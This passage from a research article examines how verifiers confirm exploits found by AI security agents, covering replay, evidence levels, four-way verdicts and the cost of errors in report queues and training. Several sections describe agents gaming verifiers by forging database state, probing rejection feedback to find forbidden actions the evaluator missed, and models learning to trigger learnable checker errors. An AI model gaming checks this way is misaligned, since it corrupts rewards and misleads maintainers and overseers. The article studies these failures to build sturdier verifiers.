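To measure detection power, researchers need exploits confirmed without the verifier under test. For the business-logic flaws in their AnonVul benchmark, Yang and colleagues first confirm that the oracle does not fire before the attack. They then replay the reference PoC on the vulnerable application, where the oracle must fire, and on a matching patched copy, where it must not. They also check that the oracle sends no requests to the application, since these might change the state it observes.

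AnonVul's environments already meet every precondition, so as it stands it can't measure how many real exploits clean replay misses. That experiment would need two baselines for each application. Researchers would use the first, which meets every precondition, to prove that the exploit is real. The verifier would have to start from the second, an ordinary installation without those preconditions.

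Agents would then write the submissions. The researchers would tell each agent where the flaw is, so that a failure to find it couldn't be confused with a false rejection. The agent would exploit the flaw in the exploration environment and write one submission in each format, such as a script that creates its own state or a declared setup with a trigger. The researchers would save these submissions and replay them whenever they changed the verifier, so that newly found exploits couldn't hide lost ones, as they could in RECEIPT's table. A separate round with feedback could measure how many rejected submissions agents can repair.

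Each real exploit would also need false claims that resemble it. Otherwise, a verifier that imported the whole exploration environment would get a perfect score.

| Test case | In the invoice example | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Real exploit | The owner archives the invoice and the attacker reads it | Accept |
| Same steps on a patched copy | The archive page now checks who owns the invoice | Reject |
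| Forged state | A database command gives the attacker permission | Reject |
| Harmful setup | The owner shares the invoice with the attacker | Reject |
| Copied signal | The PoC prints a secret found during exploration | Reject |

The people who build the verifier shouldn't see the exploits beforehand, because they could write their list of permitted setup actions to fit those exploits. MobileCybench only partly meets this condition. Zhang and colleagues fixed the properties to check before the scored runs, but tested the probes on vulnerabilities they had mostly found themselves while working on the benchmark. The 79% may therefore be higher than the probes would achieve on other people's exploits.

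For every rejected exploit, the researchers would record the stage at which it failed. In the invoice example, they would check whether the format allowed the administrator's and owner's steps, whether the invoice was in the archive before the trigger, and whether the secret then appeared. They would run each replay about ten times to tell an unreliable exploit from one that can't work.

Results should be reported separately for each kind of precondition, which requires a large experiment. Measuring a detection power of about 70% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 80 exploits. Seven kinds of precondition would therefore need more than 560, compared with the 132 flaws in AnonVul. Twenty exploits of each kind would give a margin of about 20 points, still enough to show whether a verifier accepts most exploits that need a login and almost none that need another user's data. Comparing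 two verifiers on the same submissions also takes fewer exploits than measuring either one precisely.

An easier first step would be to manually review a random sample of MobileCybench's 317 silent exploits. As a hypothetical example, if 12 of 60 sampled exploits turned out to be real, that would suggest about 63 real exploits among the 317. If the 124 exploits that the probes detected were all real, detection power would be about 124/187, or 66%. For each real exploit that the probes missed, the review could also record whether it lacked a precondition or caused harm that no probe checked.

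## What should be done with a finding that fails to replay?

Researchers can review a sample of failed exploits by hand, but a verifier in daily use needs a rule for every failure. RECEIPT accepts a claim only if the PoC works in a clean replay, while TAILOR can accept a claim even when the replay fails, provided the evidence from the original attack is good enough.

### How TAILOR judges evidence

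TAILOR's verifier, as *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* describes it, examines the record of an attack at three levels, each stricter than the one before. The flaw in Ghost, which lets anyone who has a subscriber's identifier unsubscribe that person, shows what each level adds:

1. **V1, raw runtime evidence**, is whatever the tools returned during the attack. For Ghost, this includes the server's redirect and two readings of the subscriber's record.
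2. **V2, trigger-trace evidence**, puts these outputs in order and links them to the actions that produced them. Here the order is a reading, the unsubscribe request and another reading.
3. **V3, contract-constrained evidence**, must match the effect that the vulnerability should have, at a place where the effect is directly visible. For Ghost, this is the change in the subscriber's record, where the newsletter list went from active to empty between the readings. The redirect doesn't qualify.

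For some types of flaw, V3 also requires one of the benign controls from the scenario contract.

Because these checks can't rule out fabricated evidence, TAILOR also replays attacks, either directly or dynamically. In direct replay, the verifier checks that the PoC is complete and runs it. If the PoC has a formatting error or an unfilled placeholder, TAILOR may repair it a limited number of times. Dynamic replay is for attacks that need a multi-step workflow. An agent rebuilds the workflow from the saved evidence and the scenario contract, runs it and collects new evidence, which the verifier judges by the same three levels.

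TAILOR accepts the claim if either the original evidence or the new evidence from replay reaches V3, so an attack that already has V3 evidence doesn't need replay.

Both kinds of replay run in the target environment, which would still contain the forged invoice permission, so either could pass. The original record could pass too, because it would show the attacker's request followed by the secret. The control would also be met, since the application would refuse a third user without that permission. A careful reader might notice the database command in the record, but none of the three levels requires every precondition to have been created through a permitted channel.

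### What each rule protects

Lyu and colleagues chose their rule so that false reports would not waste developers' time. A maintainer who receives a finding from RECEIPT can run the PoC and go straight to deciding how serious the flaw is. The strict rule also suits training, where accepting a false claim rewards the behaviour that produced it.

TAILOR's rule keeps real exploits that a single script can't repeat, such as one that deletes a passkey. A replay-only rule would have rejected all 15 effects that TAILOR's replays failed to reproduce, including any that were real.

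The looser rule is also safer for TAILOR than it would be for an agent looking for new flaws, because TAILOR starts from vulnerabilities that are already public. In the 85 cases with both an agent's own report and a verdict, the verifier rejected only 5 claimed successes. Either the agents were usually right or the evidence review was lenient, and the paper has no independent check to show which. Lyu and colleagues found that an agent's own reports are much less reliable in a search for new flaws.

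A verifier could use dynamic replay without trusting the target environment. An agent would rebuild the workflow from the record as a fixed script, which the verifier would run from the trusted baseline. If the agent rebuilt the workflow wrongly, the script would usually just fail. Neither paper tests this combination.

### Why "not reproduced" does not mean "false"

A replay can fail because of bad luck, a time limit, a broken installation or a faulty oracle. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) replayed each report of a kernel crash four times. Of the 248 distinct findings it accepted, only 186 had a main PoC that crashed the kernel every time. A verifier that ran each PoC only once would have missed about 11% of the accepted reports. Some rejections had little to do with the kernel. For one model, 10 of 16 were due to builds that exceeded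 the time limit.

*Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) reports that 32 of 150 sampled older public vulnerabilities remained unreproduced after extra effort. It attributes 22 of these failures to environments the researchers could not set up and 8 to incomplete reports. The other two had no explanation, so only those failures might count against the vulnerability itself.

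A replay can also appear to fail because the oracle is wrong. In Chen's comparison with patched software, 10 signals were specific to the vulnerable version, and the scripts' own success checks missed 4 of them.

A failed replay lowers the chance that a claim is real. Suppose an agent submits 100 claims, 40 of them real, and the verifier accepts 30 of the real ones and none of the false ones. A claim's chance of being real drops from 40% before replay to about 14% after a failed replay, because 10 of the 70 claims that failed are real.

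### Four verdicts instead of two

An "accept" or "reject" verdict hides these differences. The four verdicts below combine the designs described so far, and no single system uses exactly this set.

| Verdict | When the verifier gives it | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed from the baseline | The attacker script creates everything that the baseline lacks | The baseline already contains the owner's archived invoice |
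| Confirmed under named preconditions | The verifier carries out a permitted setup, and the trigger and controls give the expected results | The administrator enables archiving and the owner archives the invoice |
| Not reproduced | No valid replay produced the signal, for a reason that the verifier records | The script requests an invoice number from the exploration session |
| Relies on a forbidden channel | The signal depends on an action that the threat model excludes and that has no permitted equivalent | A database command grants the attacker permission |

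The last verdict needs positive evidence, such as a diagnostic replay in which the secret appears only when the forbidden command runs. Failure after a reset isn't enough, because a reset also removes the legitimately archived invoice. The verdict applies only to the submitted proof.

*OpenAnt* already reports more than two outcomes. It tested 190 findings and labelled 144 "confirmed", 24 "inconclusive", 13 "not reproduced", 8 "error" and 1 "blocked". A yes-or-no verdict would have grouped the other 46 together, although only 13 were labelled "not reproduced". A language model wrote both the test environments and the tests, so the labels are only as reliable as those environments and tests.

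Chen's grades separate missing evidence from failure. The top grade requires a signal that matches the flaw's described behaviour and disappears both with harmless input and on a patched version. A case without the comparison to a patched version can get the middle grade, and one with other gaps counts as "incomplete evidence". A newly found flaw usually has no patch, so it can't reach the top grade until somebody writes one.

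*PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, gives its judge similar instructions. To be "confirmed", a finding with a working PoC must also pass a separate check of reachability and behaviour. If the judge could not build a PoC, it may not reject the finding solely for that reason, but it can confirm the finding by reasoning, at low confidence.

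### The same failures in a report queue and a training run

How to handle the "not reproduced" claims depends on whether anyone can review them. Suppose that 10 of the 70 failed claims above are real, sending a false report to a maintainer wastes 10 hours of work, missing a real flaw does as much harm as losing 30 hours, and a reviewer can settle a claim correctly in 2 hours. All these figures are invented.

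| Treatment of the 70 claims | Calculation | Cost in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Accept them all | 60 false × 10 | 600 |
| Reject them all | 10 real × 30 | 300 |
| Review them all | 70 × 2 | 140 |

People who run a bug-report queue should review findings that fail to replay, and this remains the option with the lowest total in hours until a review takes more than about 4.3 hours. Using the recorded reasons for failure to choose which findings to review can lower the total further. If 20 of the findings failed because of time-outs or setup errors, and those 20 include 8 of the 10 real flaws, reviewing only them takes 40 hours and missing the other two flaws counts as 60, for a total of 100.

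A training run usually can't wait for a reviewer because it needs a reward immediately. At the same failure rate, the roughly 1,000 vulnerability attempts in one of Xiaomi's training steps would leave 700 failures, which would take 1,400 hours to review. Only the options in the first two rows are therefore available, and with the same costs, all 70 claims should get a reward of zero.

More generally, if a claim has probability $p$ of being real, a false acceptance costs $F$ and a false rejection costs $M$, then accepting without review is cheaper than rejecting only when

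$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

Here the threshold is 10/40, or 25%, and the failed claims have a probability of only 14%.

In training, $F$ is probably higher, because the agent can learn to repeat whatever earned the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and finds that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of those studies, flipping the rewards for 40% of maths questions lowered a model's final score only from about 76% to 72%. False acceptances that a model can learn to trigger do much more damage. When a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", the model ended with 0.6% correct, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. A forged database row looks like an error of this learnable kind, because an agent with a shell can produce one at any time.

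A checker that makes fewer mistakes at the start of training can still produce a worse model. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared a checker that accepted wrong answers within a range on both sides of the correct number with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at first but produced a worse model, apparently because it rewarded consistent over- or underestimation.

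Some evidence suggests that false acceptances need not be worse than false rejections. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model with random errors in its unit-test rewards. The best reward was 0.878 with 50% false acceptances and 5% false rejections, and 0.896 with the rates reversed. The paper cautions that such differences don't establish a general preference for either kind of error. But a model can't learn to trigger a random error, so the result provides little evidence about forged state.

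Scoring every uncertain claim as zero also has a drawback. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that started answering in Chinese because its checker rejected English answers. If a replay verifier always rejected exploits that need another user's data, an agent might similarly learn to stop looking for them. This is a conjecture, since Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verification for agents.

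A training run can recover some of these claims automatically. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses "appeals", in which a small language model rechecks maths answers that a rule-based checker rejected. For exploits, an appeal could mean running more replays or rebuilding the workflow, but the claim would still be accepted only if a clean replay succeeded. Declaring the setup also helps, because the verifier can then confirm an exploit under named preconditions without asking a person.

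People can still check a training run afterwards. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the training record alone can't show whether accepted answers are wrong, because it would look the same if they were all correct. To detect the errors, reviewers have to establish whether some of the accepted answers are correct. They should therefore spend at least part of their time on accepted answers, whereas in a report queue the failed claims are the more obvious place to look.

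### What to tell the agent after a rejection

Explaining why a replay failed lets an honest agent repair a real exploit. Suppose its script requests invoice 102, but the owner's invoice has a different number in the fresh copy. If the agent is told only "rejected", it could abandon the finding. A message that invoice 102 doesn't exist would point it to the hard-coded number. RECEIPT gives structured feedback for this purpose.

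*OpenAnt* gives the model feedback only when a run ends in an error, such as a failed build. It returns the error message with the original finding and test code, and allows up to three retries. Chen allowed repairs to the environment but not to the exploit or the oracle. In a trial of 20 cases, changes of one to three lines produced a signal in three cases that had given none. One of the three signals also appeared on the patched version, so a repaired test can run without confirming the finding.

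The same feedback can help an agent that is optimising against the verifier. Suppose the agent declares a setup in which the owner shares the invoice with the attacker, and the verifier replies that sharing is forbidden. The agent might next have the owner add the attacker to a team, or transfer the invoice to the attacker's account. Each reply reveals more of the list of forbidden actions, and the agent may eventually find one that the evaluator forgot to include. In training, this can happen without the agent planning to cheat, because the reward reinforces whichever submission passes.

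A reasonable compromise is to show the agent its own script's errors and the responses a real attacker would have seen, but not the results of the controls. This will sometimes leave an honest agent guessing why its setup failed. In a report queue, a reviewer can explain the rejection in more detail.

Hiding the checks helps, but a verifier shouldn't depend on their secrecy. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, most attempts by an attacking model that could read the checks still passed after repeated repairs. RECEIPT's oracle is safer to disclose because each attempt requires a new random token.

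A replay verifier could rerun each accepted PoC with user names, invoice numbers and controls that the agent has never seen. If that run failed, a report queue could send the claim to a reviewer, and a training run could withhold the reward without telling the agent which check had failed. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long coding projects, similarly adds modified tests with unseen outputs to some tasks, because an agent could copy the expected outputs of the public test suites into its program.
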